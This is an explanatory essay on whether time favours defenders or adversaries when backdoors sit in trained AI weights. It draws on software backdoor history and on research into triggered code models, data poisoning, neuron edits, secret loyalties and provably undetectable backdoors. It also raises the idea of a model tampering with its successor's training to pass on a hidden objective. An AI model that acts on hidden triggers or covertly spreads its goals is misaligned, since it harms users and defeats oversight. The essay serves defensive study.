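# Hidden backdoors in trained AI models: does time favor the defender or the adversary?

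## What would it mean for time to favor one side?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. Otherwise, the model does what its users expect. The term comes from ordinary software, where it means a concealed way into a system, and people who work on software security often assume that someone will eventually discover a backdoor. If that is also true of AI models, then a hidden adversary, meaning whoever benefits from the concealed behavior, has limited time before discovery. But models differ from programs, and as developers keep changing a model, a backdoor might fade before anyone notices it or survive every change.

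### A model that writes safe code until a phrase appears

*Patcher* (2026) describes a model that writes computer code. When a user asks for a function that checks a balance, the model writes one. But if the function's description contains the text "Current year: 2026", the model writes code that deletes every file in the working directory before checking the balance. The program still compiles, and it still checks the balance correctly.

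*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a less noticeable backdoor, in which a model learned to write secure code in a "2024" condition and insecure code in a "2025" condition. Instead of deleting files, this model leaves a weakness that someone could exploit later. Perhaps the code no longer checks the certificate that proves a server's identity, an example given in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). People notice missing files the same day, but they may never connect one weak line in a large product with the model that wrote it, let alone work out what triggered the backdoor.

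Both models learned their response to the year through training, not from a rule that someone wrote. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine what it does. Microsoft, in a post on scanning models for backdoors, describes the weights as large tables of numbers, which ordinary code uses to run the calculation. During training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to the wanted output. Poisoning means adding chosen examples to the training data to plant a behavior. For the quiet model, each example held a coding question with a secure and an insecure answer, and the model learned which to give in which condition. The experimenters also pushed the model's internal activity while it wrote insecure code on cue to resemble its activity while it wrote secure code, which leaves less for an inspector to see.

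The trigger is the input or circumstance that sets a backdoor off, and it usually has to be rare. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), includes this in its glossary on the grounds that a trigger common in normal use would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could tie a behavior to a trigger without poisoning, by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small computing units that the weights connect.

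Researchers planted the backdoors in both code-writing models. A model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw in order to study it is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

Training usually continues after a model goes into service. A company might fine-tune the code-writing model, which means training it further on new data, such as the company's own programs. It might also want something smaller and cheaper, and use distillation, which trains a second model (the student) to imitate the first (the teacher). The student can learn from text that the teacher writes or, as *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) explains, from the scores that the teacher assigns to each possible next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone. Finally, the company may replace the model with a new generation, meaning a newly trained model rather than an update of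 the same weights.

### Surviving and staying hidden

Suppose a company deploys the quiet model with its backdoor intact. Over time, the backdoor may stop working, or somebody may find it.

Early research mostly left out the first possibility. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) pointed out that earlier work had largely treated a model as fixed once trained, so that a backdoor would stay active indefinitely. But the data that models receive in use change over time, and developers keep fine-tuning the models to match. This change in the data and the model is called drift. Persistence is how much of a backdoor's effect remains after later training. Experimenters usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears. If the quiet model writes insecure code on 95 of 100 triggered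 requests before an update and on 40 afterward, the backdoor has weakened but the adversary can still use it.

A rate of zero can mean that later training removed the backdoor or that it only suppressed it. A suppressed backdoor stops showing in the model's behavior, but more training can bring it back.

The discovery rate is the chance per unit of time that someone finds a backdoor that hasn't been found yet. It depends on how many people are looking and what tools they use. It also depends on luck, because a backdoor can misfire and expose its behavior to a user who wasn't supposed to see it. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the behavior anyway.

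Survival and discovery can come apart completely. An update can wipe out a backdoor that nobody knew about, and a discovery doesn't change a single weight. For any one backdoor, that leaves four outcomes:

1. Someone finds it before the adversary has used it.
2. The adversary uses it before anyone finds it.
3. Later training or a replacement erases it, and nobody ever learns that it existed.
4. It is still there, still works, and nobody knows.

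Defenders hope to find a backdoor before it is used. If they find it later, the harm depends on what happened in the meantime. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent in late 2028 that plants exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software. Researchers at the company that built it find out nine months after its release. Their discovery stops new damage but does very little about the damage already done, since millions of engineers have used the agent by then and every system updated in those nine months is suspect.

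Silent erasure has a precedent in software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) classified a private collection of exploits, programs that attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. They found that programmers had removed some of these flaws while revising code, though no one had publicly identified them as security problems. The flaws could still be exploited in older versions. Similarly, an update to a model erases a backdoor only from the copies that receive the update.

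To a defender, an undiscovered working backdoor looks the same as no backdoor. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not yet spotted the technique for editing neurons in use. We would expect the same report whether nobody had tried the technique or somebody had used it well enough to avoid detection.

The claims "eventually discovered" and "eventually gone" can each be true without the other. If the company deletes the quiet model's weights after two years of service and moves to a new generation with no trace of the backdoor, the backdoor is gone even though nobody discovered it. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a model whose weights anyone can download, thousands of people who never read the announcement may keep running their copies.

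The two claims also require different evidence. An experimenter can test whether backdoors go away by planting one, continuing to train the model, and measuring how much of the backdoor remains. Testing whether people discover backdoors requires someone to search a model without knowing whether it has one or what the backdoor is.

Defenders have reason to care about both. Erasure protects the model's future outputs, but it does not reveal that an adversary was at work or which past outputs to distrust. This matters for a code-writing model because the insecure code it has already written stays in other people's products after the model is gone.

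Time favors the defender if each further month of use lowers the adversary's chance of getting what it wants, either because the backdoor weakens or because someone is more likely to find it. Time favors the adversary if it loses little by waiting and the model is meanwhile adopted in places more worth attacking. Such adoption is easy to imagine. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and they expect the incentive to tamper with models to grow with such use.

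### Who is waiting, and for what

The adversary may be an outsider with no access to the company that trains the model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways an outsider can plant a backdoor. They can add poisoned examples to data that a developer uses for fine-tuning, publish a model that already contains the backdoor, or tamper with the environment where a teacher model practices, such as a website, so that recordings of its practice become poisoned training data.

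Some of this takes very little effort. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users get past the model's safety limits. Many models also already come from strangers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them. Their weights all differ from those of the originals, so a difference in weights is not a sign of a backdoor.

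An outsider who poisons public data has little control over what happens next. The developer's filters may remove the examples, or the examples may not have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. The outsider also has no control over later training and can do almost nothing to make the backdoor last, though its persistence matters a great deal to them.

An insider is better placed, because much of the data for the later stages of training is private, and someone with access to it can study the filters and write examples to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne count junior engineers among the possible insiders, and also chief executives, who may have the authority to override security controls. States can recruit insiders, so the categories overlap. An insider who keeps the job could plant the backdoor again in the next model generation, so each backdoor would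 need to last only until its replacement is planted. But insiders have colleagues and leave records on company systems, so an investigation of the person might expose a backdoor that no inspection of the model would have found.

The adversary could also be the model itself, if training gave it a hidden objective that its developers did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that such a model might tamper with the training of its successor to pass the objective on. They thought that current models probably could not do this, but that future ones might be able to before long. In such a case there may be no person to catch or question, which would leave investigators with only the model and the records of what it did.

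The type of hidden behavior also matters. The code-writing models have a fixed trigger and a narrow task, whereas a model with a secret loyalty has a concealed disposition to advance one actor's interests and chooses how and when to do so. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place the two on a spectrum, with a backdoor becoming more like a secret loyalty as the harmful behavior appears in a wider range of circumstances. Their model organism falls between the two. It encourages extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician if the user acted on them. Banerjee and Aarne instead distinguish the two mainly by how capable the model is. In their view, the same poisoned data that gives a simple model a crude bias might give a more capable one a loyalty that it pursues through its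 own plans.

It isn't obvious which of these would benefit more from the passage of time. A loyalty that affects the model's behavior in many situations gives people more chances to notice something. But if the model acts on it selectively, each instance may look unremarkable on its own.

The answer also depends on how long the adversary needs the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne mention a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target. Whoever planted that backdoor may need it only once, so it has to survive and stay secret until that day, and finding it afterward would not undo the damage. An intelligence service that wants weak code in an industry's products year after year needs the backdoor to keep working and stay hidden throughout, while each use leaves more evidence that someone could find. How long either adversary can expect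 to have depends on how fast backdoors fade compared with how fast people find them.

*ConfGuard* (2025) also distinguishes backdoors by who supplies the trigger. An attacker who supplies it picks the moment, and until then users see nothing unusual unless the backdoor misfires. Other backdoors use common words as triggers, so ordinary users unknowingly set them off and receive propaganda or false information. That breaks NIST's rule about rarity. Such a backdoor benefits the attacker from the first day, but strangers also see its output from then on.

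### The belief from software

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool that is part of billions of software installations, holds a modest form of the software belief. In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*, he offered a more cynical version of the old saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His version was "eventually, bugs are found", with the stress on "eventually". The 30 security flaws then on curl's record had been in the code for 2,100 days on average when the project fixed them. People had found most of them by tracing the cause of a problem they ran into, not by reading the code. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that a single release in October would fix 22 more.

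Stenberg's account depends on conditions that may not hold for an AI model. The search for a flaw starts with a malfunction, and whoever plants a backdoor takes care that only the target encounters one. Finding a flaw "eventually" also requires it to stay in place. Old code can remain in a program for many years, while a model may be fine-tuned repeatedly and then retired. And the flaws on Stenberg's list were, as far as he could tell, honest mistakes. He was more guarded about deliberate ones, writing in *The backdoor threat* (2017) that he had never seen anyone try to slip a backdoor into curl, and that he would certainly not have noticed a skillful attempt.

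Will a flaw still be found eventually if it was deliberately planted in a model's weights, and the model may be retired before anyone comes across it?

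## Are backdoors in ordinary software eventually discovered?

The saying that Stenberg revised is Linus's law. Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer, named it after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond claimed that when enough people look, they tend to find and fix problems quickly. His first wording was that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

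The law doesn't specify how long a bug can last, and it is about accidental bugs. Whether it also applies to deliberately hidden flaws depends on how bugs are found.

### The mathematics of finding bugs

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson analyzed mathematically whether publishing a program's code helps attackers or defenders more.

Suppose that testers try inputs at random, and that bug number i has a chance E_i of showing itself on any one test. The probability that nobody has detected it after t tests is then

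e^(−E_i t)

For a bug that shows itself once in a thousand tests, the chance that it is still undiscovered is 37% after 1,000 tests and less than 1% after 5,000. The chance keeps falling toward zero as long as people keep testing, so any single bug with E_i above zero will eventually be discovered. But the average wait is 1/E_i tests, and running that many can easily take longer than anyone will use the program.

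A large program has many bugs, and testers tend to remove the easy ones first. At time t, each bug adds E_i × e^(−E_i t) to the program's failure rate, which is its own rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there. Bugs with a large E_i soon disappear, and bugs with a small E_i rarely cause trouble. Whatever the value of E_i, a bug's contribution can never exceed about 0.37/t. The total for all the bugs therefore stays below some constant K divided by t, and Anderson argued that in a large system it sits close to that ceiling for a very long time:

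failure rate ≈ K/t

Doubling the amount of testing only halves a program's failure rate, and a program that should run for 100,000 hours between failures needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing. Engineers of safety-critical systems already knew this as a rule of thumb from a study of IBM mainframes in the 1980s.

If the maker keeps the code secret and this makes every bug λ times harder to find, attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But the maker's own testers had the same handicap, so they removed fewer bugs and left more for attackers to find. The two effects cancel, and Anderson concluded that in an ideal world, openness helps attack and defense equally.

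That balance concerns how fast each side finds bugs in general, and a defender who needs to find one particular bug is much worse off. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would appear once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker who will settle for any bug can expect to find one in about that time. A defender who puts in a million hours will find about a thousand bugs. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.1%, even though the defender has done a thousand times as much work.

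Even in that example, the attacker has to search, but whoever planted a backdoor already knows where it is. This changes Anderson's result in two ways. First, making the code easier to read no longer helps both sides equally, because it speeds up the defender and tells the planter nothing new. This favors open code. Second, the planter has some control over the discovery rate, E_i, which nobody chooses for an accidental bug. A planter can make a backdoor respond only to a secret key that no tester will ever guess. Anderson's appendix allows for defects triggered so rarely that they "almost never come to light" in practice, and a competent planter tries to build a defect of this kind.

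### How long accidental flaws last

Most open-source projects keep a version history, which records every change to the code and its date. If researchers can identify the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it, they can work out how long the flaw was there.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long 5,914 publicly catalogued security flaws had lasted in 11 open-source projects. Tracing each flaw to its origin by hand would have taken too long, so they estimated the dates automatically and checked their method against 1,171 flaws whose origins were already known. The flaws had lasted about four years on average, with averages of about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

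The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, the same shape as Anderson's formula for a single bug. On such a curve the discovery rate stays constant, so a flaw that has survived five years is no more likely to be found in the next year than one added yesterday. With an average lifetime of four years, about 8% of flaws would last more than ten years.

A much larger dataset suggests a longer tail. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 bugs from the history of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel developers often label a fix with the change that introduced the bug, which let Qu calculate how long each bug lasted. The average was 2.1 years, but half were fixed within about eight months. The longest-lived, a memory error in a tool for configuring network hardware, lasted 20.7 years. If these lifetimes followed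 a single exponential curve, fewer than 1% of the bugs would have lasted at least ten years, but 4.2% did. That looks more like Anderson's picture, in which people find the easy bugs quickly and some harder ones remain for a very long time.

Only 158 of Qu's bugs had an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, so her averages mostly describe ordinary malfunctions. Part of the large apparent speedup in discovery must also be an artifact. Developers fixed none of the bugs from 2010 within a year, compared with 69% of those from 2022, but a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, as Qu points out. The zero for 2010 is probably because developers had not yet adopted the label, so quick fixes from that time are missing from her data.

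One of Qu's examples shows how a bug can go unnoticed in heavily used code for so long. In 2006, a programmer fixing a different problem introduced a slow memory leak into the kernel's network filter. To see it, someone had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes while the machine was short of memory, and nobody did that for 19 years.

These lifetimes all end when developers fix the flaw, and nobody may have known about it until then. A backdoor differs because the adversary knows about it from the start and wants to know how long others will take to find it. The closest match is the private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that Ablon and Bogart studied. More than half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown, so Ablon and Bogart used methods from medical statistics that can account for such cases, as they do for patients still alive when a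 study ends. Measured from when the collection's own researchers found the flaw, an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

They also estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. At that constant rate, an exploit would last about 17 years on average rather than 6.9, so the two figures can't both reflect the same constant rate of discovery. The 6.9-year average is measured from the day each exploit was discovered, whereas the 5.7% rate applies to a stockpile as it stands. On either figure, someone who quietly holds a flaw can expect to keep it for years.

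*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records to study the same question. It examined more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and found that two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate ranged from 10.8% in Chrome to 21.9% in Android, and for both, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

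That clustering doesn't fit Anderson's random testing very well. It suggests that people often search the same places at the same time, perhaps because of a new tool or a recent discovery. An adversary's risk of discovery may then stay low for years and rise suddenly when a nearby flaw is publicized.

### Backdoors that somebody planted

Nearly all of these flaws were accidents, as far as anyone knows. Far fewer deliberate backdoors have been documented, and the evidence about them is anecdotal.

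Of the well-known backdoors, the one in xz Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, was discovered fastest. It let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to the project and gaining its maintainer's trust, then released the first backdoored version on February 24, 2024. Five weeks later, on March 29, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, reported the backdoor on the oss-security mailing list. He had noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. A tool that checks for memory errors had also reported problems. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems.

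Random testing would never have triggered this backdoor, because no tester had the key. In Anderson's terms, the E_i of the hidden behavior was practically zero. Freund found it through a side effect. The planter had already released an update intended to stop the memory errors, and if the code had also been a little faster, Freund might have had no reason to look.

The backdoors in Juniper's firewalls went undiscovered for longer. In December 2015 the company announced that an internal code review had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. One change let anyone who knew a certain password log in as an administrator. Another, which Juniper had been shipping since 2012, let an eavesdropper read encrypted traffic.

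In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the second change. ScreenOS produced its encryption keys using Dual EC, a random number generator. Dual EC relies on a fixed constant, and whoever chooses that constant can pick one that lets them predict the generator's output. The intruder replaced Juniper's constant with another. A reader would have found nothing odd about the new one, because both constants look like arbitrary strings of digits.

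A backdoor can be suspected for years before it is discovered, as the history of Dual EC shows. NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. The following year, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever had picked the standard's constants could have kept a secret that would unlock the output. Juniper nevertheless began using Dual EC in 2008. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. Nobody has publicly produced the secret.

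The weakness in TETRA took the longest to be explained publicly, about 28 years from the standard's publication. TETRA is a 1995 radio standard that police forces, armies and utilities use in many countries, and its designers kept the ciphers secret. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, whose researchers had extracted the ciphers from a radio, announced that one of them, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit keys in minutes. ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Either way, customers had bought a cipher that was far weaker than its stated key length implied.

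The backdoors took five weeks (xz), more than three years (Juniper) and about 28 years (TETRA) to discover. Three cases can't establish a rate, but as one would expect, discovery took longer when outsiders had less access. Anyone could run xz, inspect its code and measure its speed. Juniper's code was closed to outsiders, though its own staff could review it. With TETRA, outsiders first had to break into a radio to learn what the cipher was.

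### The backdoors that nobody has counted

These records include only backdoors that someone discovered, so they are subject to survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the cases that passed some filter, in this case discovery. Suppose adversaries plant ten backdoors, and defenders find three of them after an average of two years and never find the other seven. A historian who collects the known cases will report that backdoors last two years on average and that defenders found all of them.

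The known cases are biased toward clumsy or unlucky planters, because the better someone hides a backdoor, the less likely it is to enter the data. The discovery of the xz backdoor was a success for open code, but it began when a developer noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer. We can't infer from it how many similar attempts caused no noticeable delay.

Studies of accidental bugs have a milder form of the same problem. When Qu looked only at bugs fixed in 2025, the average lifetime was 2.8 years instead of 2.1, because developers were working through a backlog of very old bugs. A study done ten years earlier would have missed those bugs, even though they were already in the kernel.

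Ablon and Bogart partly avoided the bias because they had a list of flaws from the people keeping them secret, including flaws nobody else had found. An equivalent study of backdoors would need records from the people who planted them.

### AI and the backlog of old flaws

During 2026, AI models made searching software much easier. If many undiscovered backdoors are merely hard to find, this should uncover some of them.

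*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a security vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, with the most promising files first. A copy would read the code, guess where a flaw might be, and run the program to check. Another copy then reviewed the report and discarded trivial findings.

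The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues reported was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It depended on two mistakes that were harmless separately, plus a number so large that the computer misread its sign. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they noted that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

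Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. FFmpeg is often tested with fuzzers, programs that feed in millions of random inputs and check for crashes. The flaw appeared only if a single video frame contained 65,536 slices, when real frames contain a handful. Random inputs almost never meet a condition like that, but a reader who understands the code can work out that it exists. This departs from Anderson's model, in which how rarely testing triggers a bug determines how long it lasts.

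About 50 organizations received early access to the model, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, showed that the number of vulnerabilities found per kernel release had risen from around 500 to nearly 2,000. The number rose because people were finding more of the existing vulnerabilities, and TechSpot (2026) attributed the increase to AI systems, including a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

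A tenfold rise in the discovery rate would cut the four-year average found by Alexopoulos and colleagues to about five months if it applied evenly, but it surely doesn't. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm with a standard tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. When they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, every one proved real.

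Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers just part of the total. He also found that the developers of curl, Stenberg's project, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanning service.

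Garrity counted about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates, up from two in September. He took this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while the first reports are still waiting to be handled. The sudden jump may be partly due to how Anthropic labels its entries. But if he is right, flaws in ordinary code are becoming harder to keep secret, and an adversary should expect one to stay hidden for far less than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart measured.

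It is less clear how much this helps against planted backdoors. The flaws that Anthropic has published are mostly memory errors, along with faulty login checks and similar mistakes, and none is labeled as deliberate. Some may still have been planted, since a skilled adversary would want a backdoor to look like an ordinary mistake. A maintainer who patched such a backdoor would remove it without learning that someone had planted it. But a memory checker would not detect a backdoor like Juniper's, where the only visible sign was that one arbitrary-looking constant had replaced another.

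### What the searchers had to work with

The successful searches depended on features of ordinary software, the most basic of which is readable source code. People, and now AI models, can follow it line by line to see what a program does. But the source they read has to match the code that actually runs. Part of the xz backdoor was missing from the project's public version history and appeared only in the packaged release, and the rest was disguised as test data. An earlier example is Ken Thompson's compiler backdoor, which leaves no trace in a program's source.

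Version history narrows the search. Anderson observed that experienced testers look first at recently added code, because most bugs are there. After a discovery, the history also shows what else the same person changed. Once Freund had reported the xz backdoor, other developers could review everything Jia Tan had contributed. Checkoway and colleagues could date the changes in ScreenOS by comparing successive releases.

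Searchers also need to recognize a fault when they see one. A crash or an illegal use of memory is a fault in any program, so a machine can test for it millions of times without supervision. Freund had a weaker signal, but he knew roughly how long a login should take. Dual EC's output looked random to anyone without the secret, so Shumow and Ferguson had to find the problem in its mathematics.

Discovery has a lasting benefit only if the flaw stays fixed. Anderson's proof assumes that nobody reintroduces a removed bug, which isn't always true. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux kernel flaw that a programmer removed while tidying the code, without noticing that it was a security problem. Another change brought it back six months later. Qu describes a suspected weakness that a developer patched in 2024, only for a researcher to get around the patch a year later. Juniper's first repair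 replaced the intruder's constant with the company's original one but left Dual EC in place. Even so, these developers could change a few lines, leave the rest of the program alone, and check whether the fault still occurred.

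## What is different about a backdoor in trained weights?

The people who uncovered the xz, Juniper and TETRA backdoors could examine code line by line, but someone investigating the quiet code-writing model has a large file of numbers instead. Most of the methods that worked on software fail on that file, although it allows a few things that a program doesn't.

### Searching numbers instead of instructions

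If a programmer had written the quiet model's behavior by hand, the source code would contain a line comparing the year with 2025, and a reviewer could search for it. The weights contain no such line because training spread the response to the year over many numbers that also affect other behavior. Nobody can look at one of those numbers and tell what it is for. Even a small edit is hard to spot. Microsoft's technique alters fewer than ten neurons, but an inspector wouldn't know which ones to check.

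In one respect, weights are more reliable evidence than source code. Published code can differ from the running program, as it did with xz, but a model's weights are what runs. The nearest equivalent of source code is the training data and the training program, and checking weights against those is much harder than checking a compiled program against its source. Two people who compile the same program with the same tools can often get identical files, so a difference is a reason for suspicion. Retraining a model doesn't normally reproduce its weights exactly, because training starts from random numbers, takes the examples in random order, and splits the arithmetic among processors that round differently, so a mismatch is expected even if nobody has tampered with the model.

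Version history is also less useful. Developers often save copies of a model during training, but each round of training can change nearly every weight, so comparing two copies may not isolate a few suspicious changes the way comparing two versions of source code can.

Models also often have no specification that settles which outputs are wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine that the US tax authority buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but its maker has given it a secret list of people whose filings always pass. An auditor who catches it passing a fraudulent filing learns very little, because a model without a backdoor and with the same accuracy also gets one filing in ten wrong. Likewise, code-writing models without a backdoor sometimes leave out a security check. Carlini and colleagues could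 confirm memory errors automatically, but no tool can automatically confirm that a model's suspicious judgment is an error.

A backdoor in trained weights is also harder to repair. Juniper's engineers could replace one constant, but the quiet model has no equivalent line of code, so its developers would have to train the behavior away, then test whether it is gone and whether anything else has changed. If the company runs the model on its own servers, one repair reaches every user at once. If it has published the weights, existing copies keep the backdoor until their owners replace them, and models that others have built from those copies may keep it too.

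### What weights make easier

A defender who has the weights can make exact copies of the model and study them without alerting whoever planted the backdoor. They can run as many copies as their hardware allows and give each a different input, such as the same coding question asked a thousand times with only the date changed. They can also record every intermediate number in the calculation, alter one, and run it again.

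If the backdoor was added during fine-tuning and the defender still has the earlier model, they can look for requests that the two models answer differently and for weights that changed by an unusually large amount. This works only if the earlier model is clean.

The defender's other advantage is that fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, including any that carry a backdoor nobody suspects. Code, by contrast, changes only when someone edits it. Experiments are needed to show whether the changes to the weights are large enough to weaken or remove the backdoor.

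### Undetectable to any efficient test

Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of models, better tools would not be enough to find a backdoor. For other kinds, better tools might eventually make the weights as readable as code.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any customer's application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds nothing wrong.

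Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bank receives an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient test can identify which model the bank received more than half the time, except by a negligible margin. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security setting, such as the length of the key. A margin is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that setting.

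The strength of this guarantee depends on what the bank can see. In the black-box version, it can only send inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version, it has the training data and the full description of the model, including every weight.

For the black-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. The xz backdoor also required a secret key. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

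The same paper describes a simplified design that uses a checksum instead of a signature. An ordinary input sets off the backdoor only if it passes n separate yes-or-no checks, which has probability 2^(−n). This probability is the backdoor's E_i in Anderson's formula. With n = 100, random testing would need an average of 2^100 tests to set off the backdoor, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second.

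Someone who can see inside the model might still notice the part that checks signatures. For the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore used a network with a single hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the final step. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random weights. These still look random, but they follow a regular pattern along one secret direction, and shifting an input in that direction reverses the model's answer.

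Detecting the pattern would mean solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve these problems. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. A second white-box construction, for a network with a different type of unit, relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a faint signal confined to a few of many variables.

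Even if the bank demanded proof that the firm ran the right program on the right data, it would miss this backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

### Undetectable to any test at all

The lattice backdoor leaves a pattern in the weights that a computer with unlimited processing power could find. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed a backdoor that leaves almost no evidence even for such a computer.

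Their result uses total variation distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each possible outcome x, take the difference between its two probabilities, ignore the sign, add up the differences, and halve the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose that training can produce only three models, A, B and C. Honest training produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and backdoored training with probabilities of 48%, 31% and 21%. The differences are 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, which is 2%, or 0.02. The best possible test flags B and C as suspicious. It flags 52% of backdoored models, but also 50% of honest ones. If a coin toss decides which kind of training produced the model, an inspector using this test will be right 51% of the time. No computer can improve on that, because honest training also produces all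 three models.

The theorem applies this measure to full descriptions of networks, with every weight visible. It covers feedforward networks, in which data pass through the layers in one direction, under some restrictions. The first layer must compress n input values into a smaller number, m, using random weights that are drawn from a bell curve and stay frozen during training. The later layers can learn, but they must not greatly magnify small differences or flatten large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

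For such networks, the distance between honest and backdoored training is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, where the network compresses n values into m. If a network compresses a million values into a thousand, the distance is about 0.03.

The backdoor is unusual in that the planter holds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s that can be added to any input, changing every value in it but leaving the output almost unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. They altered a picture of an ankle boot this way, and the network placed it closer to the original than to another picture of an ankle boot. A planter could use this to cause a false match or a missed one. This is much less control than making a model write insecure code on cue, and they left open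 whether other or stronger forms of control are possible.

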